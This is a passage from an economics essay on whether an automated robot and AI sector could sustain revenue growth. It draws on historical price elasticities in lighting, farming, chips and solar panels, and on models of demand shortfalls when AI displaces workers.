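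OpenAI seems to have responded that month by cutting the price of Luna, which competes with cheap open models, by four fifths. It left Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading developers' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of ability. The developers can therefore match low prices and still cover their costs, but doing so means giving up much of their profit on older abilities and charging high prices only for what open models cannot yet do.

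Developers also spend much of their revenue on chips, data centers and electricity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about 3-fold a year, roughly as fast as its revenue. Even if customers' spending on AI keeps growing quickly, developers may have no more left to invest in robots and factories than they do now.

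Chip owners are in a strong position as long as computing is scarce. *There's not enough AI* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company's chips are sold out at cloud providers. It also shows that the list prices of top models have been rising. Google's flagship went from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations.

Scarcity may not last, though. In Song's model, the income from a fixed stock of chips shrinks toward zero if better software lets the chips do ever more work while demand stays the same. The income persists only if customers continue to want more than the chips can deliver. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, doubled in one quarter. At those rates, demand has to grow very fast just to keep the chips busy at current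 prices.

An automated sector that built its own chips, data centers and power plants would keep most of the money that developers now pay suppliers. It could earn a good income from computing even if competition made the models free. A sector that owned only the models and rented everything else would have much less left to spend on copper and land.

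## What happened to revenue when prices collapsed in other industries

The estimates of E for robots and AI services come from young markets. Older industries show what happened to revenue after prices had fallen much further.

### Artificial light

Light is a popular example of a good that people soon had enough of. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas takes the example from Garicano and writes that the price of light fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s. According to Imas, people did not use 40,000 times as much light, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy.

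Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, used three centuries of British records to study demand for light. They calculated the price of light from the prices of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity and the efficiency of each type of lamp. They measured light in lumen-hours, and a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives off a million of these in about 1,400 hours. In the table, spending is price times quantity, in pounds of the year 2000.

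| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Share of income | National spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% | £0.14 billion |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% | £0.92 billion |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% | £2.6 billion |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% | £2.8 billion |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% | £1.9 billion |

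Over two centuries, light became 3,200 times cheaper and total use rose about 43,000-fold, or almost 12,000-fold per person. Use grew far more than the price fell, partly because incomes rose tenfold. Spending on light rose 18-fold in the nineteenth century, changed little until 1950 and then fell by about 30 percent. Light is now a tiny expense, but the early rise in spending contradicts the popular claim that people soon had enough of it.

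These figures are rough, and *Seven centuries of energy services*, an earlier paper by Fouquet and Pearson, put the rise in total use at 25,000-fold. The pattern was also different for richer households. A middle-class urban household's spending on light fell from about 4 percent of its income in 1800 to less than 1 percent in the 1990s, according to econlife's *the light side of economic growth* (2018). Much of the growth in revenue probably came from people who could barely afford light at first.

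To separate the effects of price and income, Fouquet and Pearson estimated both elasticities for every 50-year period in their data and averaged the results around each year. The price elasticity, E, was about 1.2 until the 1840s, rose to 1.7 in the 1860s, dropped below 1 around 1900 and has since stayed between about 0.4 and 0.8. The income elasticity peaked at more than 3 in the 1890s and was about 0.3 by 2000.

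They discarded some implausible results for the years between 1850 and 1870, and they warn that the method could have produced the pattern. But a simple calculation also supports it. If both elasticities had been 1 throughout, use per person would have risen less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century, but it actually rose about 230-fold. In the twentieth century it would have risen about 500-fold, but it actually rose about 50-fold.

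Demand became so elastic because new groups of people got access to good light and found new uses for it. Gas pipes were too expensive for many households, but kerosene lamps reached poorer families from the 1860s, and coin-operated gas meters followed in the 1890s. People could work, study and meet friends after dark. Once they were used to this, they gained little from even brighter rooms.

Total use of light doubled about nine times in the nineteenth century. A sector that doubled its output every year would go through the same growth, from candlelight to the point where revenue stopped growing, in about nine years. It would also have to use less input per unit of output, as lighting firms did. The price of light fell much further than the price of fuel because each generation of lamps produced more light from the same energy.

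### Farming

Demand for food is much harder to expand. Economists have known since the nineteenth century that richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food, a pattern called Engel's law. Meanwhile, output per hour of work on American corn, oats and wheat grew about 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year from the mid-nineteenth century to the early twentieth, according to estimates cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019).

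In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described farming as a treadmill, on which farmers have to keep adopting new technology just to stay in business. A farmer who buys a better machine has lower costs than the neighbors and earns more for a while, since one farm is too small to affect the price of wheat. The neighbors then buy the same machine, the harvest grows and the price drops. The early adopter's extra profit disappears, and farmers who did not modernize lose money and often sell their land to those who did.

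Suppose E is 0.25, a plausible value for a staple crop. A 10 percent larger harvest then lowers the price by 32 percent and farmers' combined revenue by 25 percent. E is so low partly because American farmers receive only about 15 cents of each dollar spent on food, so cheaper wheat hardly changes the price of bread.

American farms nearly tripled their output between 1948 and 2021 with roughly the same total amount of land, labor and materials. But farming's share of GDP fell from 7.7 percent in 1930 to 0.7 percent in 2002. The economy grew about 13-fold between 1930 and 2002, so farming's contribution to GDP, adjusted for inflation, rose by only about a fifth. That contribution excludes what farmers spend on fuel, fertilizer and other inputs, so it is close to what an automated sector would have left after paying for its inputs.

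Buyers spent the savings from lower prices on other things, as Baumol's cost disease predicts. Harford (2025) remarks in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that another doubling of farm productivity would barely register in GDP statistics.

Governments have tried to help farmers by limiting supply and creating demand. The United States began paying farmers to plant less in 1933. Ethanol for cars now uses more than a third of American corn, largely because federal law requires fuel companies to blend in biofuels. With government support, a crop can therefore find a large new use even though people can eat only so much of it.

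### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen studied three American industries in which demand was elastic at first and inelastic later. Inflation-adjusted prices fell about a thousandfold for cotton cloth between 1810 and 2011, and about a hundredfold for steel between 1860 and 2011. Bessen's very rough estimates of E are:

| Industry | Early E | Late E |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
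| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen explains the decline with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people value the same good differently for different uses. When cloth is expensive, a family buys only a first set of clothes. As cloth gets cheaper, the family buys more clothes and eventually curtains. While most uses are still too expensive, a small price cut makes many of them affordable, so E is high. Once people have cloth for nearly everything they want, they buy little more when the price falls further.

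The robot example shows how much this matters. Suppose the number of uses for a robot declines exponentially with their value, which is one of several common patterns for which Bessen proves that E falls along with the price. If *N* is the total number of uses and *m* their average value, sales are

*Q* = *N* × e^(−*P*/*m*)

and E is simply *P* / *m*. If E is 3 at the starting price of $20,000, *m* is about $6,700. Revenue peaks when the price reaches that level, at about two and a half times its starting value. At the $6,000 floor set by bought-in inputs, sales have grown 8-fold, instead of 37-fold with a constant E of 3. The sector gets three doublings rather than five.

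In the model in Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017), labor is an industry's only cost and competition keeps prices equal to that cost, so revenue equals the wages the industry pays. The number of workers therefore measures how much human labor that revenue could buy. Bessen estimates that technology and demand alone would have cut jobs in textiles from 336,000 in 1950 to 98,000 in 2011, and in steel from 514,000 to 153,000. By this measure, revenue in both industries would have fallen by about 70 percent. An automated sector whose revenue fell that much could buy far fewer hours of mining or machining than before.

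The estimates have several weaknesses. In Bessen's main version, demand depends on prices relative to wages, so E combines the effects of cheaper goods and higher incomes. Bessen also counts yards of cloth and numbers of cars without adjusting for quality, though people who own enough cars may still pay for better ones. A better car at the same price is effectively a price cut. Adjusting for quality would increase the measured price fall and quantity by the same factor, which would move E closer to 1 in both the early and late years.

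Part of the car industry's early growth came from replacing horse-drawn vehicles. American workshops made 538,000 carriages and buggies in 1914 but only 34,000 in 1921, which left carmakers few sales to take from them. Robot makers would likewise gain customers quickly while robots replaced human workers, and would then depend on new uses for further growth.

### Computer chips

The chip industry has kept finding new uses for its product for longer than most industries have. Worldwide chip sales rose from about $50 billion in 1990 to about $440 billion in 2020. Over the same period, the price of a megabyte of computer memory fell more than 10,000-fold, from roughly $100 to well under a cent.

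If all chips had become cheaper at that pace, customers would have bought about 90,000 times as much computing and memory, which implies an E of about 1.24. But world income in dollars also nearly quadrupled, and adjusting for this with the formula for growing income lowers E to about 1.1. So even in this successful industry, demand may have been only slightly elastic, about the same as in the best estimate for AI services.

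On these assumptions, the amount of computing sold doubled every 1.8 years, while revenue took almost ten years to double. Chip makers could sustain this growth in output because they kept fitting more transistors onto the same area of silicon, so each unit of computing needed less material. An automated sector with similar revenue growth could not double its copper purchases every year.

Demand stayed above the critical level because manufacturers kept putting chips into new products, from personal computers to phones and data centers. Most of these products could not have been built with 1990 chips at any price.

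Even so, chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after customers had bought too much during the internet boom, and did not return to their 2000 level until 2004. An industry that expands too quickly can lose revenue even after a long period of growth.

### Solar panels since 2023

Chinese solar manufacturers are now in a much longer slump. Their revenue from panel exports rose for years to a peak of $42.3 billion in 2022. By 2025 it had fallen to $23.7 billion, according to *China's solar panel industry is losing money* (datacanvas), which uses data from the energy think tank Ember. Yet they shipped more panels every year, and exports reached a record 248 gigawatts in 2025.

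Revenue per watt fell from 27 cents to 9.5 cents. Dividing revenue by price gives exports of about 157 gigawatts for 2022, so exports rose only 58 percent while the price fell 65 percent, an E of about 0.44. Sales within China did not make up for the lost export revenue. The four largest integrated makers together took in about $15 billion a quarter in 2022 and 2023, but less than $10 billion in every quarter since the start of 2025.

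After China set new climate targets in 2020, local governments competed to attract solar factories with land, tax breaks and cheap financing. CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that by 2024 the world could make more than twice as many panels as it installed. Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024.

Demand for solar panels also depends on things that solar companies do not make, such as grid capacity. *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* (陆, 2026) reports that JA Solar, a large panel maker, expects Chinese demand to slip in 2027 because local grids have little spare capacity and solar power earns less at midday. Cheaper panels do little to solve either problem.

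TCL Zhonghuan, another large maker, says that prices are now close to cash costs, which are what a company must spend to keep producing, excluding the cost of factories it has already built. This is what the robot example predicts for competing sellers with too much capacity. Of 22 companies in the main solar supply chain, 19 lost money in the first nine months of 2026, and the 22 together had a net loss of 31.4 billion yuan, according to 魏 (2026), in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*. Longi has lost money for 12 quarters in a row, and its debts have grown from 57 to 67 percent of its assets.

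Chinese regulators have tried to stop the solar price war since 2025. They acted against sales below cost that summer, and prices stabilized, according to Jiemian's *China's solar industry enters a deeper adjustment*. Daqo, which makes polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, returned to profit in the third quarter. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon maker Daqo back in black, Wacker and OCI in limbo* attributes this to a price rise induced by the government. China's polysilicon output fell in 2025 for the first time in 12 years, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years*.

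Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) reports that by September 2026, oversupply had again pushed polysilicon prices below the average cost of production. Daqo lost 2.0 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year, slightly more than its total sales.

Polysilicon plants were expected to run at about 35 percent of capacity in October. At the end of that month, the industry still had 587,000 tons in stock, enough for six and a half months. Planned output for November was about 6,000 tons below demand. At that rate, it would take eight years to use up the stock.

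Regulators are now trying to force out weaker producers as well as police prices. They have tightened limits on energy use and introduced common accounting rules that make it easier to prove a company is selling below cost. National energy standards take effect in January 2027, and makers expect them to force older plants to close. There are some signs of recovery. Jinko's loss shrank from 1.73 billion yuan in the second quarter to 290 million in the third, though Trina went from a small profit to a loss of 1.67 billion. Makers tried to charge more abroad in the third quarter, but SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) found no broad recovery in prices.

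Demand in China has meanwhile fallen sharply. Developers installed 111 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, 54 percent less than a year earlier, when many had rushed to finish projects before guaranteed electricity prices ended. But installations grew by 38 percent in the third quarter.

Exports have done better, rising 24 percent in value to $17.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA*. Some of the increase was stockpiling before China ended a tax rebate for solar exporters on April 1, as TaiyangNews' *China Solar Module Exports Down 9%, Cells Up 44% In 2M 2026* describes. Foreign factories that compete with China's panel makers also bought more Chinese cells and wafers to make their own panels.

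The low E since 2022 may understate long-run demand. A reader of the datacanvas article argued that the world could need an average of 1,000 to 1,500 gigawatts of new panels a year over the next 15 years, enough to keep today's factories busy. Exports to Africa and the Middle East have grown more than eightfold in five years. But buyers need time to build grids, find financing and learn to use cheap power, while an automated sector that doubled annually would grow eightfold in three years.

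### China's exports and the tariffs they met

Chinese manufacturing as a whole is the closest current example of a sector outgrowing domestic demand. China exported about $3.8 trillion of goods in 2025, 5.5 percent more than in 2024, and its trade surplus reached a record of about $1.2 trillion. Export prices fell on average, so volumes grew faster than revenue.

The gap between export volume and revenue was wider in solar. From January to October 2025, exports of wafers rose by 8.3 percent, cells by 91.4 percent and modules by 6 percent, but total revenue fell. Jiemian reported a decline of 13.2 percent, while PV Tech reported 3.2 percent.

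Other countries responded with tariffs to protect their own manufacturers. In 2024 the United States imposed a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars, and the European Union added up to 35.3 percent to its usual 10 percent. American tariffs on most Chinese goods briefly reached 145 percent in April 2025. Chinese exports to the United States fell by about a fifth that year, but sales elsewhere grew by more than enough to offset the loss. But redirected exports can lead to new barriers. Mexico raised its tariffs on many Asian goods to as much as 50 percent in January 2026, and fear of new EU measures contributed to the stockpiling of solar panels early that year.

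A tariff would make it harder for an automated sector to find more buyers by cutting prices. With a 100 percent tariff, a robot that leaves the factory at its $6,000 floor costs the buyer $12,000. Sales can then grow to at most 2.2 times their level at the tariff-free starting price of $20,000 if E is 1.5, compared with 6.1 times without the tariff. If E is 3, the limit drops from 37 times to 4.6 times.

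The comparison with China has limits, some of which favor the automated sector. China exports far more than it imports, so part of its export earnings becomes savings abroad. A sector that sold robots only to buy copper, bearings and land would spend everything it earned. Its suppliers would gain customers, and their governments might be less eager to keep its products out, though local manufacturers would still object.

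In other ways an automated sector would have a harder time than China. China's factories pay wages to workers who buy many of the country's products, while automated factories would pay hardly any. Speed is an even larger difference. Chinese exports equal about 3 percent of world output. If they doubled every year at constant prices, they would match today's world economy in about five years. Governments reacted strongly to growth of a few percent a year, so they would probably act before then.

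### When revenue rose and when it fell

The table compares the cases with usable figures. Lighting revenue is adjusted for inflation, while chip and solar revenue is in current dollars.

| Case | Price | Quantity | Revenue | What buyers did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British lighting, 1800–1900 | 32-fold fall | 580-fold rise | 18-fold rise | Lit homes and streets, worked and studied after dark |
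| British lighting, 1900–2000 | 100-fold fall | 74-fold rise | 26% fall | Used more light but spent the savings elsewhere |
| Chips, 1990–2020 | More than 10,000-fold fall (memory) | About 90,000-fold rise, if all chips fell like memory | 9-fold rise | Put chips into new kinds of products |
| Chinese panel exports, 2022–2025 | 65% fall | 58% rise | 44% fall | Bought more panels, but more slowly than makers expanded |

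Revenue rose where the starting price shut out most potential buyers, as it did for light in 1800, cotton in 1810 and cars in 1910. The first capable robots would also be too expensive for most potential buyers. But unmet demand alone can't sustain revenue growth for long, because each price cut uses up some of it. Chip revenue kept growing for decades because engineers kept inventing products that needed more chips.

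Revenue fell or stagnated where something other than price was the main limit on how much people bought. Cheaper food did not make people hungrier, and solar customers still needed grid connections that solar makers could not provide. This is why solar revenue could go from rising to falling within a year, even though billions of people still want more electricity.

The speed of growth also mattered. Lighting firms took a century to raise output about 600-fold, and customers used that time to lay pipes, buy lamps and change their habits. Robot makers that doubled output every year would achieve the same increase in less than a decade, so their customers would have much less time to adapt.

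But an automated sector could remove some of these obstacles. Solar makers must wait for utilities to extend the grid, whereas a sector with enough robots could offer to build the power lines along with the panels. AI might also invent new uses for cheap goods faster than people did. Neither change would help much with food or other goods that people already have enough of, and the sector would still need permission to build.

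## Where the buyers' income comes from

The sector's customers earn part of their income from the sector. When a robot maker pays for copper, bearings and land, the money goes to miners, machinists and landowners, who can spend it on robots, houses and AI services. If every dollar the sector paid out came back as sales, the sector could apparently grow without running short of customers.

### Say's law and reciprocal demand

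This argument is a version of Say's law, which holds that supply creates its own demand. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, illustrates it with a shoemaker and a pizza maker. Each gets something to trade for the other's product by making their own. But if each doubts that the other will buy, both may stop producing and live on berries.

Say's law does not determine how much copper a robot can be exchanged for. John Stuart Mill answered the same question for trade between countries with the principle of *reciprocal demand*. Each country pays for its imports with its exports, so the rate of exchange settles where each wants to buy exactly what the other wants to sell. The country that is keener to buy gets the worse rate.

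Suppose a robot trades for two tons of copper, and the sector sells 100,000 robots a year for 200,000 tons. The next year it offers 200,000 robots, which would bring in 400,000 tons at the same rate. But if people outside the sector have less use for the second 100,000 robots than for the first, each robot will trade for less copper. If E is 1, all 200,000 robots will still bring in only 200,000 tons. The sector's sales pay for its purchases in both years, as Say's law requires, but it gets no more copper in the second year than in the first.

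### Where the circle can break

Money spent on human services can still return to the sector, as long as the people who provide those services want machine-made goods. In a simple example, people outside the sector save nothing, and they spend 30 cents of every dollar on the sector's goods and 70 cents on one another's services. If robot makers pay them $600 million for inputs, $180 million comes back in the first round of spending. The other $420 million goes to nurses, teachers and musicians, who spend 30 percent of it on the sector's goods, returning another $126 million. After enough rounds, the whole $600 million has returned.

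The robot-manufacturing sector can buy land with its output only while someone outside the sector wants more machine-made goods. A landowner who already has enough robots might still accept more of them for a plot of land and use them to pay a nurse, but only if the nurse, or someone the nurse buys from, has a use for them.

Even when all the money the sector spends returns to it, the return takes time. If each round of spending takes three months and the sector doubles its purchases every year, the returning money covers only 61 percent of the sector's current spending. For a sector that grows by 3 percent a year, the figure is 98 percent. Banks or investors could lend the faster-growing sector the difference, but the amount would double every year.

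The sector can also lose sales when people save. Suppose people save 10 cents of each dollar, spend 27 cents on the sector's goods and spend 63 cents on one another's services. About 73 cents (27/37) of every dollar the sector pays out eventually comes back as sales, and the rest ends up as savings. Robot makers who spend $600 million on inputs get back about $438 million. Usually someone borrows the other $162 million and spends it on a house or a factory. But if people want to save more than others want to borrow, the excess goes unspent and the sector loses those sales.

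### Imas's model of lost wages

Most households live on wages rather than on sales of copper or land, and capable robots could eliminate many of those wages. Imas describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts, and each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The owners buy 200 items a day, though the machines could produce 10,000.

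Imas then works through a model in which output equals whatever people buy, even if machines could make much more. People buy a basic amount, which rises as prices fall but only up to a limit, plus a fraction of their income. This fraction is the *marginal propensity to consume*, the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends on consumption. Imas sets it at 0.90 for workers and 0.20 for owners. Output is then

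basic consumption / (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

where the average weights workers and owners by their shares of income. In Imas's example, AI cuts prices by 30 percent and replaces most workers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average marginal propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Basic consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38 / 0.38 = 100 | 40 / 0.765 = 52 |

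Output falls by almost half, although the economy could produce far more than before. This result assumes that people already have nearly all the basic goods they want, so a 30 percent price cut raises basic consumption only from 38 to 40. Basic consumption would have to double, to about 77, to keep output at 100. If cheaper goods raised it more than 2.1-fold, output would grow even if workers earned nothing.

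The result also depends on owners spending only 20 cents of each extra dollar, because they have little left to buy. If new products raised that to 58 cents, output would stay at 100.

A third assumption is that nobody invests what the owners save. Imas relaxes it in a second version, where savings can pay for new machines. Investment starts at 15 percent of output and would have to rise above 50 percent to prevent a slump. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to raise it that much, output drops to about 37, even lower than in the first version, because firms with too few customers also stop investing.

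Imas calls investment of over half of output unrealistic unless profitable investments become much more plentiful. An industrial explosion would provide such investments, at least for as long as a new robot can earn back its cost within months. An economy that reinvests half of its output, as in Binder's calculation, would absorb about as much saving as Imas's example requires. The slump Imas describes is therefore more likely if AI replaces workers without making new factories very profitable, or after the most profitable factories have been built.

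Imas expects weak demand to slow AI-driven growth but doubts that it would shrink the economy. For that to happen, the labor share would have to fall very far, and it would probably fall gradually, since people would keep some work that requires trust, physical presence or a legally responsible human. Rich people have also kept finding new things to buy, and governments would probably step in before output started to fall.

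*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) cites a 2020 model by Gries and Naudé in which automation increases inequality, demand becomes the limit on output and growth stagnates. Even a slowdown in growth would hurt a sector that needs its revenue to double.

### The layoff trap

Firms could foresee that layoffs will lose them customers and still have no reason to keep their workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models identical firms whose workers are also their customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but the loss of that worker's spending is spread across every firm in the market.

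In an illustrative example, a worker earns $100 and AI does the same work for $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on these firms' products, so each replacement reduces the firms' combined sales by $35. The cost of fitting AI into each further job also rises, reaching $35 when a firm has replaced 35 percent of its workers and $70 when it has replaced 70 percent.

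A single firm that served the whole market would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop automating at 35 percent. With seven firms, each bears only $5 of the loss it causes, so it continues to 65 percent. With a very large number of firms, each continues to 70 percent. At that level, workers' combined income has fallen by 49 percent, compared with 25 percent under the single firm. The owners have gained nothing, because lower sales and the cost of installing AI have offset everything they saved on wages.

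Robot makers would be in a similar position to the owners of Cournot's mineral springs. Each robot a maker sells to a factory might leave the other makers with fewer customers, but a maker that turned down the order would lose the sale, and its competitors would get most of the benefit.

The key assumption is that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. In the example above, the problem disappears if they spend at least half. The basic model also keeps the quantity of goods fixed, so buyers gain from lower prices but get no more goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits in industries that are laying off many workers. They acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to cause this.

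### A spiral of layoffs and falling demand

Weak sales could also lead to more layoffs. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) describes a spiral in which layoffs reduce spending, lower spending shrinks profit margins, and firms respond by replacing more workers. New kinds of work counteract this by employing displaced workers. Chen is particularly concerned about well-paid office workers, because the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending and do much of the work that AI can take over.

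Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different assumptions. In the typical simulation, the displaced workers found new work. In about 14 percent of them, demand fell short by more than 30 percent. Chen calls the simulations a stress test rather than a forecast, so the 14 percent is not an estimate of how likely a crisis is.

The model assumes that people spend 85 cents of each dollar they earn from work and 15 cents of each dollar they earn from capital. Chen notes that published estimates for capital income are 30 to 40 cents. If the labor share fell from 56 to 40 percent and output stayed the same, consumption would drop by 21 percent with the model's 15 cents, but by 13 percent with 35 cents.

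Chen's derivation of the point where the spiral becomes unstoppable is also doubtful. In the formula in the main text, a stronger displacement effect makes the economy more stable, but Chen concludes the opposite.

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects to a similar scenario from the firm Citrini Research. He argues that when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more, which acts as a natural brake. Chen accepts that falling prices could offset lost wages, but expects the effect to be weak if firms keep the savings, if people spend mostly on things like housing and health care, or if they have large debts that don't shrink with prices.

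Lower prices may well keep production from collapsing, but they raise the automated sector's revenue only if E is above 1.

### When people save too little

In Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues' *Robots Are Us*, the problem is too little saving, rather than too little spending as in the models so far. People work when they are young, either writing code or providing human services, and save part of their wages for old age. These savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. When people are old, they spend everything they have.

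A technical advance then makes code last longer. At first the economy booms, because programs that stay useful for longer are worth more, and this raises programmers' wages. But old programs pile up and do most of the work, so firms need fewer new ones. Wages fall, so young people save less and the next generation has fewer machines to work with.

In a simulation that Imas summarizes, people save only a small part of their wages. After a technological advance, national income rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. The stock of machines and buildings shrinks by 65 percent, and wages fall by 25 percent. When people save much more, the same advance makes them permanently better off.

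In a related model from *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), harm is also more likely when people save little. In some versions, small improvements in robots make people worse off in the long run, while large ones make them better off.

The key assumption is that investment in machines depends on young workers' savings. An automated sector that reinvests its own output would not need those savings, so this kind of decline does not describe an industrial explosion well. It better describes what could happen to the human-run economy, whose customers would have fewer assets to draw on if falling wages kept them from saving.

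### Why cheaper machines might raise wages

All of these declines depend on workers losing income, but standard economic theory gives a reason to expect their income to rise. Caselli and Manning (2017) show in *Robot Arithmetic* that new technology raises the average wage as long as machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods, of which $30 goes to the owners of machines and $70 to workers. A new technology then lets the same machines and workers produce $110 worth. If machine owners tried to keep the extra $10, other investors would build more machines, and the competition would push the return on machines back down. The supply of workers can't be increased this way, so employers compete for them and bid up wages until workers get the extra $10.

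The theorem is about the average, so some groups may still lose. If people can easily move between occupations, every group gains. The theorem compares the economy before the change with the economy after it has fully adjusted, so it leaves out any hardship in between. The labor share may still fall even if the theorem holds, because the number of machines may grow faster than wages.

Caselli and Manning list cases in which wages could fall. Robots might need a scarce material, such as a rare earth, whose owners would then collect the gains. Interest rates might rise, which would give machine owners a larger share of output. Technology might also help firms raise prices further above costs.

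An industrial explosion could easily meet the first two of these conditions. Copper and land are scarce inputs, and if a robot factory can double its money in a year, nobody will lend at today's interest rates. Binder expects the early build-out to raise machinery prices, so the condition about machine prices might also fail for a time. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary automation than about a sector that doubles every year.

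Acemoglu adds in *Capital and Wages* (2025) that the standard link between more capital and higher wages holds only if the extra capital does not change which technologies firms develop. Cheap robots would probably encourage firms to develop methods that need fewer people.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines can do essentially all work. They find that workers' share of income falls toward zero in almost every case, but that wages may rise or fall, depending on whether the economy grows faster than that share shrinks. Suppose output doubles every year for five years while workers' share falls from 50 to 5 percent. Output grows 32-fold, so wages buy 3.2 times as much as before, but only a twentieth of what the economy makes.

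Whether wages rise depends partly on how closely robots resemble workers. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If immigrants have different skills from the people already there, both groups gain from working together, although some workers lose. If the skills are identical, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone.

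Wages can fall if robots draw equipment away from workers. In one model, owners can use a machine either as a robot that works alone or as a tool for a person. When robots improve, owners turn tools into robots, which leaves the remaining workers with less equipment. In one version, if tools contribute a third of what people produce with them, wages fall unless workers' own productivity improves at least half as fast as robots do.

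Scarce land and other natural resources make wage growth less likely. When only machines improve, wages keep rising if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below one divided by these resources' share of income. That share is now less than 5 percent, so the limit is above 20, and wages would fall only if robots were almost perfect replacements for people. If robot makers' demand for copper and factory sites raised the share to 30 percent, the limit would drop to about 3.3, and wages could fall even if robots were less perfect replacements.

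Some human work may keep its value because customers want a person to do it. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts and religious services. People who earn a living this way could still buy robots and houses, but economic theory cannot predict how much others will pay them.

### Who owns the land and the shares

If wages fall, the sector's sales will depend more on who receives non-wage income, which comes mainly from land, mines and company shares. At Imas's spending rates, a wealthy landowner spends $20 of an extra $100 in royalties. If 30 percent of all spending goes to the sector's goods and workers' own spending keeps circulating, the sector eventually gets back $16. If the same $100 went to workers, the sector would get back $73.

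A tax, a dividend or a public wealth fund could shift income in this way, but its effect on the sector depends on who pays. The table shows the effect of transferring $100. The last column subtracts the cost of inputs for the additional goods, at 30 percent of the goods' price, and anything the sector itself pays. The calculation assumes constant prices and leaves out the further income that these input purchases create.

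| Where the $100 comes from and who gets it | Change in the sector's sales | Change in what it has left for expansion |
|---|---|---|
| From wealthy landowners to workers | +$57 | +$40 |
| From some workers to other workers | none | none |
| From savings that nobody would have invested to workers | +$73 | +$51 |
| From the sector's profits to workers | +$73 | −$49 |
| From the sector's profits to wealthy shareholders | +$16 | −$89 |

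Demand rises when money moves from savers to spenders, or when the government borrows idle savings and spends them. Moving money between people with the same spending habits only changes who does the buying.

A tax on the sector's profits would increase its sales but reduce its ability to grow, because at best the sector would get back its own money in exchange for robots that cost something to make. The economy as a whole could still gain if the profits and the machines would otherwise have sat idle. But if the sector would have spent the money on new factories, the tax would shift demand from machinery to consumer goods.

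#### Land and mines

The sector has to pay for copper and land no matter who owns them, so spreading their ownership more widely costs it nothing and may bring it more customers. If the sector's owners bought the mines and land themselves, they would no longer have to pay royalties to outsiders, who would lose that income.

Dividing land equally does not always make overall wealth more equal. In Song's simulations, it halves inequality in access to scarce goods when the largest landowners also have the most money, but when they have the least money, it creates inequality where there was none.

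#### Shares and dividends

Shareholders can get cash from their shares only by receiving dividends, selling shares or borrowing against them. A sector that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends, and a shareholder who sells gets the money from another investor. Rising share prices can still encourage people to spend more of their other income. In *AI briefing*, a talk for the Economic Policy Institute, Josh Bivens judged that stock market gains had so far supported American spending more than investment in AI had. He also considered the gains more fragile than the investment, since a fall in share prices would reduce spending just as investors were becoming less willing to pay for new factories.

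#### A public wealth fund

Imas's preferred remedy is a public fund that owns shares and pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's Permanent Fund. Citizens could not sell their stakes, so nobody could lose them through a bad decision or a scam. Imas argues that the fund would support demand without discouraging investment the way a tax might.

Whether the fund leaves the automated sector with less to reinvest depends on where the fund gets its money. Alaska's fund was built from oil revenue, which companies owed for the oil anyway. A fund that collected royalties on copper and land would likewise take nothing extra from the sector, and might bring it customers. A fund that owned shares in the sector and required it to pay dividends would reduce what it could reinvest, much as a profit tax would.

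Another advantage of broad ownership is that a permanent stake would give citizens both an income to spend and an asset they could not use up. This matters because Imas's model implies that payments should go to people who will spend them, whereas *Robots Are Us* recommends payments to people who will save.

#### Basic income and taxes on automation

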